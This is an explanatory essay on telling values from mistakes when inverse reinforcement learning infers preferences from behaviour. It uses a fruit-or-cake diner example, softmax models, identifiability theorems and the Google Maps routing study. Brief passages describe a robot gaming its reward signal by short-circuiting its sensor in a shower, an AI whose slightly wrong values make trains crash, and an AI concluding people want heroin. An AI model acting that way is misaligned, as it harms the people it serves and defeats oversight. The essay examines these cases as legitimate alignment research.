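# Telling values from mistakes when preferences are inferred from behaviour

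## The problem: which choices express a preference and which are mistakes

Preference inference means working out what people value by watching what they do. Economists developed their version in the 1980s, and AI researchers followed over a decade later with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), according to Rawat and Rust's (2026) survey of the two fields, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. But people often do things they don't want to do, so a system that takes every choice at face value will learn their mistakes as preferences. If it too readily discounts choices as mistakes, it will overrule people about their own lives.

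Suppose an observer watches a diner choose between fruit and cake at 200 lunches. She is rested at 100 of them and tired at the other 100. She chooses fruit at 80 of the lunches when she is rested but only 20 when she is tired, and cake at the rest. What does she want?

Perhaps she values fruit and slips when she is tired (the fruit reading). Perhaps she values cake, but on rested days she has the energy to worry about her weight or her colleagues' opinions, and these worries inhibit her from choosing it (the cake reading). Or perhaps her tastes change with tiredness, as a person wants a coat in January but not in July, and there is very little to correct (the changing-taste reading). Many people will lean towards the fruit reading, mostly because of beliefs about cake and willpower that don't come from the 200 lunches.

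The pattern is plausible. Shiv and Fedorikhin (1999), in *Heart and Mind in Conflict*, offered people chocolate cake or fruit salad while they held a number in memory. According to figures from the paper quoted by the blog Weighty Matters (2010), 63% of the students with seven digits to remember chose the cake, against 42% of those with two. Mental load is not quite the same as tiredness, though, and the experiment compared groups of students rather than following one diner over many months. It also doesn't show which choice better reflects a person's values. Students who chose the cake reported being driven more by emotion, and those who chose the fruit salad more by thought, but somebody still has to decide which is the better guide to what a person wants. *The Effect of Decision Fatigue on Food Choices*, a 2025 review, treats such behaviour as a mistake by discussing it under the label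 "suboptimal food choices". That is a sensible view about health, but people also value other things when they choose lunch.

### The terms, applied to the diner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe the problem in terms of a reward function and a policy. A *reward function* assigns a number to each action in each situation, representing how much the person values it. If we interpret the diner as preferring fruit, her reward function assigns 1 to fruit and 0 to cake, whether she is rested or tired. Her *policy* gives the probability that she takes each action in each situation. She chooses fruit with probability 0.8 when rested and 0.2 when tired. An observer who watches enough lunches can estimate the policy as precisely as they like, but can never observe the reward function.

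The *planner* is the mapping from a person's reward function to their policy, and it includes all their biases and limits. On the fruit reading, the diner's planner is roughly that when rested she takes the dessert with the higher reward at 80 lunches in 100, and when tired she takes the richer dessert at 80 lunches in 100, whatever the rewards are. On the cake reading, she takes the dessert with the higher reward at 80 lunches in 100 when tired, and the less rich dessert at 80 lunches in 100 when rested, whatever the rewards are. The changing-taste reading needs only a simple planner, on which she takes the dessert with the higher reward at 80 lunches in 100 in either state. A planner and a reward function that together reproduce an observed policy are a *decomposition* of it, and the diner's policy has at least these three.

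| Reading | Reward for fruit and cake | Lunches that were mistakes | Value lost over 200 lunches | What a helper should order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 1 and 0 | 20 rested cakes, 80 tired cakes | 100 | Fruit always |
| Cake | 0 and 1 | 80 rested fruits, 20 tired fruits | 100 | Cake always |
| Changing taste | 1 and 0 rested, 0 and 1 tired | 20 rested cakes, 20 tired fruits | 40 | Fruit when rested, cake when tired |

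The fourth column is the diner's *regret*, which is how much value she loses, under a given reward function, compared with acting optimally. An observer who picks the reading with the least regret, because it makes her look the most sensible, is assuming that people nearly always get what they want. That is part of what the observer was trying to find out. An observer who followed the same rule with smokers would conclude that they love cigarettes, even those who hate smoking and cannot stop.

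A *random error* is a departure from one's values with no pattern, so it averages out over many choices and does little harm to the inference. On the fruit reading, the 20 rested cakes could be random errors (she was distracted, or the waiter misheard), and the observer only has to count, because she chose fruit the other 80 times. The 80 tired cakes are a *systematic error*, or bias, which recurs in the same direction and does not average out. Cake leads by 60 after 100 tired lunches and by 600 after 1,000, so an observer who goes by the majority grows more certain of something false. Armstrong and Mindermann stress that real human error is largely systematic, and they mention time-inconsistency, loss aversion, forgetfulness and false beliefs among its forms.

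The last term is *identifiability*, which is whether the available kind of data, in any quantity, would single out one answer. The diner's lunches alone can identify her policy but not her values, because all three readings would fit 200,000 lunches in the same proportions exactly as well as they fit 200. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the more general result that, without assumptions about the planner, any reward function is compatible with any behaviour.

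### What inverse reinforcement learning takes in and gives out

IRL is the task of inferring an agent's reward function from its observed behaviour. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans say that such a method needs two inputs. The first is a description of the world, which gives the possible situations, the possible actions, and the probability that an action in one situation leads to another situation. The second is a record of each situation the person was in and the action they took. For the diner, the record has 200 lines, and the output is four numbers, one for each dessert in each state. The description of the world hardly matters in her case if today's dessert has no effect on tomorrow's tiredness. It matters a lot for a driver, because a turn that looks pointless now may help three streets later, and the method has to take that later benefit into account.

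The Bayesian version of the method scores each candidate reward function by how probable it makes the record, and combines that score with a prior. Calculating that probability requires a planner. The diner example shows how much the result depends on the planner. Suppose there are only two candidates, "she always values fruit" and "she always values cake", and they start with even odds.

Under the fruit reading's planner, each fruit she chooses when rested favours the fruit candidate by 4 to 1 (0.8 against 0.2), and each cake she chooses when rested favours the cake candidate by the same factor. The tired lunches carry no information, because under this planner she chooses the richer dessert whatever she values. Rested fruits outnumber rested cakes by 60, so the odds for fruit are 4^60, or roughly 10^36, to 1. Under the cake reading's planner, the rested lunches carry no information and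 the tired ones favour cake by the same odds. Under the simple planner, she follows her rewards at 80 lunches in 100 whether rested or tired, so the 100 fruits and 100 cakes cancel out and the odds stay even. The same record can therefore leave an observer practically certain of fruit, practically certain of cake, or undecided, depending on which planner the observer assumes.

A milder version of this problem occurs when the mistake comes from wrong or missing information. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who travels to a café without knowing that it has closed. A method that assumes people have full information cannot represent the trip as a mistake, so it infers that the person wanted something else, such as a walk.

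The idea of IRL goes back to Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998), and the first algorithms to Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). The abstract of the 2000 paper defines the task as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior", which assumes that the person makes no mistakes. Taken literally, this would make the diner indifferent between fruit and cake, since a person who strictly prefers one dessert and always acts optimally never takes the other. Even when behaviour is optimal, many reward functions can explain it. A reward function that is zero everywhere always fits, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, because it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell dealt with this by preferring reward functions that differentiate the observed policy as much as possible from other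 policies. They also named suboptimal behaviour as an important problem for later work.

Later methods mostly treat mistakes as random noise, usually with the softmax choice model, in which people choose better options more often but not always. This is still standard. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes IRL methods as assuming optimal behaviour plus "decision-noise". In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) object that people are often still finding out what they like, as when someone tries several genres of film before settling on thrillers. Watching a romantic comedy early on was hardly a mistake, but it is weak evidence that the person loves romantic comedies. There is work on particular biases, but Rawat and Rust still find "relatively little" on inferring the rewards of people whose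 rationality is limited. They also cite a program that can beat every human at chess as a reason to doubt that humans optimise perfectly.

### Why infer a reward instead of copying behaviour

Imitation learning trains a system to do whatever the person does, so it needs no view about which choices were mistakes. Ng and Russell argued for inferring the reward function instead, because it is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". They also had a scientific use in mind, since reinforcement learning might serve as a model of how humans and animals learn, and such a model needs a reward function.

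The evidence supports the point about transfer fairly well. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues with a four-legged artificial "ant". When two of its legs stopped working, a controller trained by imitation failed completely, whereas a reward function learned from demonstrations let the ant develop a new crawling gait. They also report that Barnes and colleagues inferred a reward function for routes from 110 million Google Maps trips, and that using it for recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. For the diner, a new situation might be a menu with sorbet. Her past orders don't include sorbet, but someone who knew what she liked about fruit could make a decent guess about whether she would order it.

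The other reason is to do better than the person does. A helper that copied the diner perfectly would order her cake at 80 of every 100 tired lunches. If she values fruit, a helper that knows this can order fruit every time and recover the 100 units of value she loses by choosing for herself. But if the helper wrongly concludes that she values cake, it will order cake at all 200 lunches, and she will lose 200 units instead of the 100 she would lose with a perfect copy. Trying to correct a person's mistakes is therefore riskier than copying her choices if the helper misidentifies the mistakes.

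### Christiano's argument

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that more data and better computers would not be enough to solve this problem. In what he calls the "easy goal inference problem", the system has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. Its task is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano regards even this problem as wide open.

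In most of machine learning a more accurate model is a better one, but Christiano argues that a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a system mimic that person. To do better than the person, the system needs a model of the person's mistakes, so that it can discard some parts of the person's policy and keep others. Christiano therefore calls this error model "the main affair". Testing predictions doesn't help to build it, because all three readings of the diner predict her lunches equally well. He thinks writing the error model by hand would be at least as hard as writing a complete model of human behaviour. In his view, people are not rational agents with some noise added. He suspects that any principled answer to what the human brain is optimising would be something like "reproductive success", which is not what anybody meant by their values.

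Besides lunches, the complete table includes what the diner would say if asked and what she would choose after a month of reflection. The answer may well lie there, but the observer still has to decide which responses to trust. If the diner says "fruit" when rested and "cake" when tired, the same three readings remain possible. An observer who trusts her reflective answer over her hurried one is already assuming something about which states of mind produce mistakes. That assumption may be correct, but it doesn't come from the table.

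A better reply is that a helper doesn't need to solve the whole problem. If it only needs to avoid disasters, it can leave the dessert question open, as long as it knows that the diner would rather not be poisoned, and nearly any reasonable account of her mistakes implies that. Christiano himself allows that simple error models have been good enough in narrow domains where people behave more or less rationally, such as driving, but he doubts that they will be good enough for designing a city or running a company. This seems right, and it means that the problem gets harder as people hand over more judgement to the system. He also takes seriously the possibility that progress in cognitive science will show that the question is badly posed, because there is no fact about what the diner "really" wants.

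When a speaker says something odd, linguists similarly have to decide whether the sentence follows a rule of the speaker's language or is a slip. They call the speaker's knowledge of the language *competence* and the actual use of language *performance*. Performance depends on competence, but also on memory, attention and slips.

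## Treating mistakes as random noise

Most IRL methods separate values from mistakes with a single formula, the softmax (or Boltzmann) choice model. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) describes it as "the default model of stochastic choice" in reinforcement learning. Developers also use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward inferred from people's judgements of its outputs. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), they usually treat the noisiness of those judgements as one fixed number.

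### How the formula sorts choices

In the softmax model, the probability of an option is proportional to exp(beta × value), where the value includes whatever the option leads to later. With two desserts, this becomes

P(fruit) = 1 / (1 + exp(−beta × d))

where d is the value of fruit minus the value of cake. The parameter beta measures consistency. A person with a beta of 0 chooses at random, and a person with an infinite beta always takes the best option, as *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) explains.

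When the diner is rested, she chooses fruit at 80 lunches in 100, which is odds of 4 to 1. The formula gives odds of exp(beta × d), so beta × d must be ln 4, or about 1.39. Since d is positive, she values fruit more, and the 20 cakes were errors. With two options, the formula treats the dessert she chooses more often as the one she values more, and her other choices as mistakes. When the stakes vary, it also predicts that mistakes are rarer when they lose more value. If the gap in value were twice as large, the rested diner would choose the worse dessert at about 6 lunches in 100.

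The lunches fix only the product of beta and d. Beta could be 10 and d 0.139, which would mean she has a mild preference and follows it carefully, or beta could be 0.1 and d 13.9, which would mean she is careless about something that matters a lot to her. Researchers often set beta to 1. This is harmless when comparing things that the same person chooses between with the same consistency. For example, if her choices also show how she trades dessert against money, fruit is worth the same number of extra pounds to her whatever beta is. But if two people want a restaurant's last portion of fruit, their past choices can't show who would mind going without it more, because the more consistent chooser may just be more careful.

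*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* derives the softmax formula from axioms, including one that the odds between two options shouldn't depend on what else is on the menu. This axiom leads to implausible predictions when options are duplicates. If the restaurant adds a second, identical cake, the odds of fruit against each cake stay at 4 to 1, so the predicted chance that the rested diner chooses fruit falls from 80% to 67%, although nothing about her has changed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts that softmax is useful but argues that inferring people's values accurately requires richer models of their limits.

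### When the errors have a pattern

An observer who ignores tiredness and pools all 200 lunches will estimate d as 0 and conclude that the diner is indifferent, which is false on all three readings.

An observer who records tiredness will notice that a single gap of zero fits badly, because two separate gaps, one for each state, make the 200 lunches more than 10^16 times as probable. But the gap for tired lunches comes out at −1.39, so the observer concludes that the person's taste changes with tiredness. Assuming a lower beta for tired lunches doesn't avoid this conclusion. As beta falls to 0, the better option's share falls towards 50% but never below it, so no amount of random noise could make someone who prefers fruit choose cake at 80 lunches in 100.

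The Bayesian version can go wrong quickly. Suppose an observer sets beta to 1 and starts with even odds on only two possibilities, that d is +1 (she values fruit) or −1 (she values cake). Each fruit she chooses multiplies the odds for fruit by e, or about 2.7, and each cake divides them by the same factor. After ten tired lunches with 2 fruits and 8 cakes, the odds for fruit have fallen by a factor of exp(6), to about 1 to 400, and the observer is 99.75% sure that she values cake. If she actually values fruit, her errors were the eight cakes, not the two fruits as the observer infers.

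A lower beta makes the observer more cautious, but only until it has seen more lunches. If beta is 0.1, the same ten lunches leave the observer just 65% sure that the person prefers cake, but 100 tired lunches in the same proportions produce the factor of exp(−6) again. Still, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* found that estimating beta, instead of assuming a value that may be too high, improved inference even for many systematic biases.

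### Two explanations of the noise

There are two different accounts of why a person's choices follow the softmax formula. Economists mostly use a random-utility model, which Rawat and Rust trace to work by McFadden in 1973 and Rust in 1987. In this model, each option's value is the sum of a part that the observer can model and a shock that only the chooser knows about. Perhaps the pears looked unripe that day, or the cake was lemon. The chooser always takes the option with the highest total, so on this account the diner made no mistakes. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel (type 1 extreme value) distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly softmax, and 1/beta measures how widely the shocks vary.

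In IRL the randomness belongs to the policy. Some methods add a bonus for entropy, or unpredictability, to the person's reward. Rawat and Rust object that it's unclear why anybody would care about the entropy of their own policy. Other IRL researchers treat the randomness as error. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say the softmax model captures an "inability to optimize" the true reward. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives an argument for this use of softmax. Suppose a person settles for options that are good enough, so that their average reward falls short of the best possible by some fixed amount. Of all the patterns of choice with that shortfall, softmax has the highest entropy, so it assumes the least about the person beyond the shortfall.

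These accounts imply different ways to help the diner. Suppose that on rested days fruit is worth 1 to her on average and cake is worth 0, and that beta is ln 4.

| Why she sometimes chooses cake | Value per lunch if she chooses | Value per lunch if a helper always orders fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Tastes the observer can't see | 1.16 | 1.00 |

If the cakes were errors, she gets 1 unit at 80 of every 100 lunches and nothing at the other 20, so the helper leaves her 20 units better off. If they reflected hidden tastes, she took cake only on days when she would enjoy it more than fruit. Her average per lunch is (1/beta) × ln(exp(beta) + 1), which is 1.16, so the helper leaves her 16 units worse off over 100 lunches. The choice probabilities are identical in the two cases, so they can't show which one holds, and this is a serious gap in the method for anyone who wants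 to use it to help people.

Rawat and Rust also mention a third account, by Matejka and McKay, in which people make softmax choices because gathering information takes effort and they decide how much to gather before choosing. If that is why the diner orders cake, a clearer menu might help most.

To decide between these accounts, an observer needs a view about which causes are good reasons for choosing a dessert. If the observer finds that the cake was lemon on all the cake days, hidden tastes look like the right explanation. If it was at the front of the counter on those days, most people would say that she was nudged into a mistake. Both discoveries make her choices more predictable, so the observer can't tell a taste from a mistake by predictability alone.

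The random-utility model also has a problem with systematic errors. Rawat and Rust call its assumptions about the shocks restrictive and say that economists make them largely to keep the computation manageable. A craving that lasts a week violates the assumption that shocks are independent over time. The two accounts differ only about the 20 fruits, and on either one, an observer who applies softmax to the tired lunches concludes that the diner values cake when tired.

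### What stays hidden when the formula is right

Even if people's choices follow softmax and the observer knows beta, the observer can recover only the differences in value between the options in each situation, not the values themselves. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that one unknown remains for each situation. With n situations and k actions there are n × k rewards to find, but the policy contains only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each situation must add up to 1. The diner has four rewards, and the observer gets only two numbers from her lunches. She would choose dessert the same way whether fruit and cake were worth 1 and 0 or 101 and 100, but the observer can't tell from her lunches how much she likes being rested.

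This matters more when choices have later effects. A second diner is always rested the day after eating fruit and always tired the day after eating cake. She chooses fruit at 71 lunches in 100, whether she is rested or tired. Her beta is 1, and she counts tomorrow's rewards at 0.9 of today's. One explanation is that she likes fruit 0.9 more than cake and doesn't mind being tired. Another is that she likes the two desserts equally but values a rested day 1 more than a tired one, which makes choosing fruit today worth 0.9 more. Both explanations give a d of 0.9, so both predict that she chooses fruit with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.9)), or about 0.71.

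These two reward functions are related by *potential-based shaping*. Shaping assigns each situation an arbitrary number, called its potential. It then adds 0.9 times the potential of the next situation to the reward for each action and subtracts the potential of the current one. Over a long series of choices, these additions and subtractions cancel, except for an amount that depends on where the person started, so the ranking of plans stays the same. With a potential of 1 for being rested and 0 for being tired, shaping turns the reward function of someone who loves rest into that of someone who loves fruit. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that shaping, like multiplying all rewards by a positive number, leaves the best policy unchanged, and that no other change to the rewards is guaranteed to do so. For a softmax chooser, multiplying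 the rewards does change behaviour unless beta is divided by the same number.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that, when beta is known, shaping accounts for nearly all of the ambiguity. The only other ambiguity is that reward can be moved between the possible results of an action, as long as the average reward stays the same.

An observer can always get a perfect fit by using the logarithm of each choice's probability as its reward. For the second diner, this gives −0.34 for fruit and −1.24 for cake, which is the fruit lover's reward function shifted by a constant. Rawat and Rust use this trick as a warning, because it works for any policy that gives every action some chance, including a compulsive gambler's. The resulting reward function is just the policy written in another form, and it treats everything people do for the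 sake of the future as something they enjoy now.

Economists often deal with the remaining unknowns by assuming a reward for one action in each situation. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serialised fiction in which Lee and colleagues set the reward for quitting a story to zero. For the second diner, the equivalent would be assuming that skipping dessert is worth zero whether she is rested or tired, which rules out the possibility that she enjoys being rested. Rawat and Rust call such assumptions "far from innocuous", because a wrong one still fits the observed behaviour perfectly but gives false predictions about new situations.

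### Watching the same person in a second environment

Suppose the second diner changes her routine so that dessert no longer affects how she feels the next day. If she loves fruit, she will keep ordering it at 71 lunches in 100, but if she only cares about being rested, she will order it at 50. The observer can use the new lunches to work out how much she likes each dessert for its own sake, then subtract this from what the old lunches showed to find how much she values a rested day. Together, the two environments determine all four rewards, except for a constant added to all four.

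Cao and colleagues prove the general result that two environments are enough to identify the reward function up to a constant, as long as they are different enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an intuitive version of this requirement, that no false reward function can be a shaped version of the true one in both environments at once. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact test for n situations. The two environments together must supply 2n − 1 independent equations, which is three for the diner.

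The theorem also assumes that the person chooses by softmax, and that the observer knows beta, how actions lead to new situations, and how heavily the person discounts the future. The observer must have watched long enough to know the policy in both environments. Most importantly, the reward function must be the same in both. The theorem allows that no reward function may fit both sets of choices, which would at least warn the observer that one of the assumptions is false. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards that can change over time, where the ambiguity arises again at every step. They reduce it by looking for the reward function that changes least often, which is plausible for some tasks but is another assumption about the person.

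Cao and colleagues also warn that small estimation errors can change the answer greatly when the environments are nearly alike. Suppose that, after the change, the diner's dessert still determined the next day's state 99 times in 100. An error of 0.02 in the difference between the two estimates of d would then shift the estimated value of a rested day by more than 1, which is as large as the quantity being measured. The observer would need to see about 12,000 lunches in one environment to reduce the standard error of d to 0.02.

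Researchers in a laboratory can choose more informative environments. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that first cycles through the available environments and then collects demonstrations wherever they would reveal the most about the reward. In experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. The main results assume a known beta, but the paper extends them to experts who don't fit the model, with an extra error proportional to how suboptimal the expert is. The method is promising for robots because a lab can easily change the weight of an object, but it's much harder to change a person's circumstances to find out what they value.

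None of this helps an observer interpret what the original diner chooses for lunch when she is tired. An observer who assumes softmax and finds the same pattern in a second environment will become more confident that her tastes change. The theorem removes the ambiguity about rewards for a given planner, but the ambiguity is far larger when the planner is also unknown.

### The Google Maps study

The approach has worked for route choice. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes and colleagues, 2023) drew all its trips from a two-week period and used 10 million of them for testing. The largest reward model had 360 million parameters, including one for nearly every stretch of road. The team compared its routes with those of an existing system that looked for the fastest route and added hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads.

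*World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) measures the gain in route quality by the match rate, the percentage of travelled routes that exactly match the suggested one. For driving worldwide, the match rate rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16%. For scooters and other two-wheelers, the relative gain was 24%. These are large improvements on a system that people had already tuned carefully, and exact matching is a demanding test because a route that differs by one side street counts as a failure.

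Allowing for noise seems to have helped. In nine test cities, the team compared several methods using the same type of reward model. A method that assumes drivers take the single best route matched 46.8% of driving trips, while the methods that use softmax for at least part of the route all matched between 49.9% and 50.3%.

Several of the problems above also matter less for roads. Google Maps recommends the route with the highest total reward, and that route stays the same if every reward is multiplied by 10. The team could therefore choose beta by trying a few values and keeping what worked. Trips to many different destinations probably help to separate what drivers like about a road from where it leads, much as a second environment does. Drivers presumably miss different turns, so many of their errors average out.

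One of the study's successes, though, shows that a learned reward doesn't always reflect what people value. In Nottingham, the map data marked a road as private because it had a gate, so the old system sent people on a long detour. Drivers used the road anyway because the gate was almost never closed, and the new system learned a large positive reward for that stretch. The recommendation was right, but the reward was large because it compensated for an error in the map, not because drivers especially liked the road.

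The match rate measures agreement with what drivers did, which may differ from what was good for them. If most drivers in a town stick to a slow main road out of habit, a system that recommends the slow road will score well. The team tried to limit this problem by removing poor demonstrations before training. They discarded trips that contained loops or were unusually long, and relied on experts with at least five years' experience of curating route data. People therefore decided some of what counted as a mistake before the softmax model was applied. A loop, for example, may have been a wrong turn or a pleasant drive. The team still expected the system to learn some rewards that don't reflect what travellers prefer.

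## Why behaviour alone cannot settle the question

The problem with softmax is that it fixes the planner in advance. The obvious remedy is to learn the planner from the data along with the reward function, but the AI researcher Rohin Shah writes in his introduction to Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* that this can't be done "without more assumptions." The full argument is in Armstrong and Mindermann's 2018 paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. It combines a very short theorem with a longer argument about simplicity, which is much more open to doubt.

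### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann write R for a reward function, whose values lie between −1 and 1, and π for a policy, which here picks exactly one action for every situation. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, so someone with planner p and reward function R has the policy p(R). The pair (p, R) is *compatible* with π if p(R) = π. They assume that the observer knows π perfectly, so the observer can learn nothing more by watching.

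Policies in this setting involve no randomness, so it is simplest to consider only the diner's usual choices of fruit when she is rested and cake when she is tired.

The theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Then p(R) = π. With this planner, the diner would eat fruit when rested and cake when tired, whether she wanted cake at every lunch or fruit at every lunch.

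Counting the possible planners shows that the problem doesn't depend on one silly planner. Suppose we ignore how strong her preferences are and rule out ties. She can prefer either dessert when rested and either dessert when tired, so there are four possible reward functions. There are also four possible policies. A planner assigns a policy to each reward function, so there are 4^4, or 256, possible planners. Whichever reward function she has, exactly 64 of these planners turn it into her actual behaviour. An observer who initially considers every planner equally likely, whatever her values, therefore learns nothing about those values from her behaviour.

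The observer does learn something about how her values and her planner are related. If she values fruit, she makes mistakes when tired, and if she values cake, she makes them when rested. An earlier version of the paper, *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (2017), discusses an experiment in which Evans and colleagues inferred simulated agents' restaurant preferences and biases together, with decent success. They considered only six planners, none of which aimed at bad outcomes. Even then, some of their conclusions left two explanations open, such as that the agent either made very noisy choices or was naive about its own future inconsistency.

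The same gap appears in the Bayesian calculation. The probability of the diner's behaviour given a reward function is the sum, over all planners, of P(π | R, p) × P(p), and it has no value until somebody supplies P(p). Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without extra assumptions. (Saul Kripke made a parallel argument about whether a person's past behaviour fixes which rule they were following.)

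### The degenerate pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann then construct three compatible pairs that they call degenerate. Anyone who knows the policy can construct these pairs without knowing anything else about the person.

The *indifferent* planner returns the diner's policy whatever her rewards are. Paired with a reward of zero for everything, it implies that she doesn't care what she eats. The *greedy* planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Paired with a reward of 1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for anything else, it implies that she never makes a mistake. The *anti-greedy* planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. Paired with a reward of −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, it implies that every lunch she chooses is a mistake.

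The anti-greedy pair is the greedy pair with both parts negated, and the same operation works on any pair. Define the planner −p by (−p)(R) = p(−R), so that it reverses the sign of every reward and then does what p would do. If we give it the reward function −R, the two reversals cancel:

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

In the negated version of the fruit reading, the diner dislikes fruit, and when rested she chooses the dessert she likes less. She still eats fruit when rested and cake when tired.

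| Pair | Planner | Reward | What a helper should order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Fruit when rested, cake when tired, whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | Anything |
| Greedy | Highest immediate reward | 1 for her usual choice, 0 for the other | Fruit when rested, cake when tired |
| Anti-greedy | Lowest immediate reward | −1 for her usual choice, 0 for the other | Cake when rested, fruit when tired |
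| Fruit reading | Higher reward when rested, richer dessert when tired | 1 for fruit, 0 for cake | Fruit always |
| Negated fruit reading | Lower reward when rested, richer dessert when tired | −1 for fruit, 0 for cake | Cake always |

All five pairs predict exactly the same lunches, yet together they recommend every possible order. The greedy pair is the changing-taste reading without the noise, so a degenerate pair can be true. But the same construction can be applied to anyone, including a smoker who hates smoking.

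An observer can reasonably assume that nobody aims at what they like least, and so ignore the negated pairs, but that still leaves the choice between fruit and cake. The discussion under Armstrong's post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* includes a more realistic case. An AI might infer that a coffee drinker would rather not drink coffee, and drinks it only because they can't wake up without it. It might also infer that people want heroin, because anyone who tried it would go on to act as if they wanted it, and that not trying it is their mistake. The first inference is plausible and the second is appalling, but both treat what people usually do as a mistake, and both are consistent with people's behaviour.

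### How much a wrong reward function can cost

Suppose a helper orders dessert for the diner at 200 lunches, and the right dessert is worth 1 to her and the wrong one 0. If the helper orders fruit at k lunches, the diner loses 200 − k if she always values fruit and k if she always values cake. These two losses add up to 200, so at least one of them is 100 or more. The worst possible loss is 200, when every order is wrong, so no way of ordering can guarantee a loss of less than half the worst case.

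The general bound has the same proof. In symbols, regret is Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R), where V is the total reward a policy can expect and V* is the total for the best policy. Choose the reward function R for which the gap between the best and worst policies is widest, and call this gap D. The best policy under R is the worst under −R, and the reverse. If the helper's policy falls short of the best by x under R, it therefore falls short by D − x under −R, and one of these must be at least D/2. For every policy π, then,

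max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues had already proved this bound in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) for robots whose reward signal may be faulty. In one of their examples, a house robot gets the maximum signal by standing in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor. If any signal might be faulty, the robot can't safely conclude that it should bake cakes instead, because the signal for cakes might be the faulty one. A conference reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper complained that the two theorems were really the same, and the published version credits the bound to Everitt and colleagues.

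*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows that the bound is tight, using a world of two states in which the best policy is to alternate between them. That policy loses half the attainable value whichever state is the good one. For the diner, a helper that tosses a coin at each lunch loses her 100 on average, whatever she values. A helper that copies her could lose her all 200, because she might always want the opposite of what she takes. The bound allows for every possible reward function, however implausible, so it is a poor forecast of how much a real system would lose and no reason to prefer the coin. It does show that behaviour alone can't rule out the bad cases.

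*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes being cautious by choosing whatever performs best under the worst reward function that the data allow. This rule is sensible when the data allow only a few reward functions. But if the planner could be anything, the data allow every reward function, and the rule does no better than choosing at random.

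Another reviewer thought the ambiguity was already well known and that existing methods "still produce close enough performances". The results from Google Maps support that view for route choice. But the same reviewer said IRL is usually a way to mimic someone who is good at a task, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann worry about systems that try to do better than the person.

For systems that optimise a reward function, the function may need to be right nearly everywhere. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) take Armstrong and Mindermann's result as established and ask how close an AI's values must be to human values. In one example, an AI controls two railway switches, which together have four possible settings. It values three of the settings exactly as people do, but it gives the highest value to the fourth, which makes two trains crash.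 A system that only predicted people's preferences would be right about three of the four settings, but one that chose the setting with the highest value would cause the crash.

### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't help

When several explanations fit the same evidence, people normally prefer the simplest. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagines a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could distinguish this theory from general relativity. We reject the angels as an unnecessary complication, and if we are wrong it hardly matters, since the predictions are the same. Choosing the wrong explanation of someone's preferences does matter, because a helper that acts on it may do something the person doesn't want, such as ordering the wrong dessert.

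Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object. Their argument starts with the simplest compatible pair. Suppose its shortest program is a million bits long. A short extra instruction applies the planner to the reward function, which gives the policy. A few more lines turn the policy into an indifferent planner and attach a reward of zero. If the extra code takes 100 bits, the indifferent pair has a program 1,000,100 bits long. The same method produces the greedy and anti-greedy pairs, so all three are within about 100 bits of the minimum, and more data about the person would not change this.

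The same reasoning applies to negation. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes a line or two of code, so a sensible pair and its negation have nearly the same complexity.

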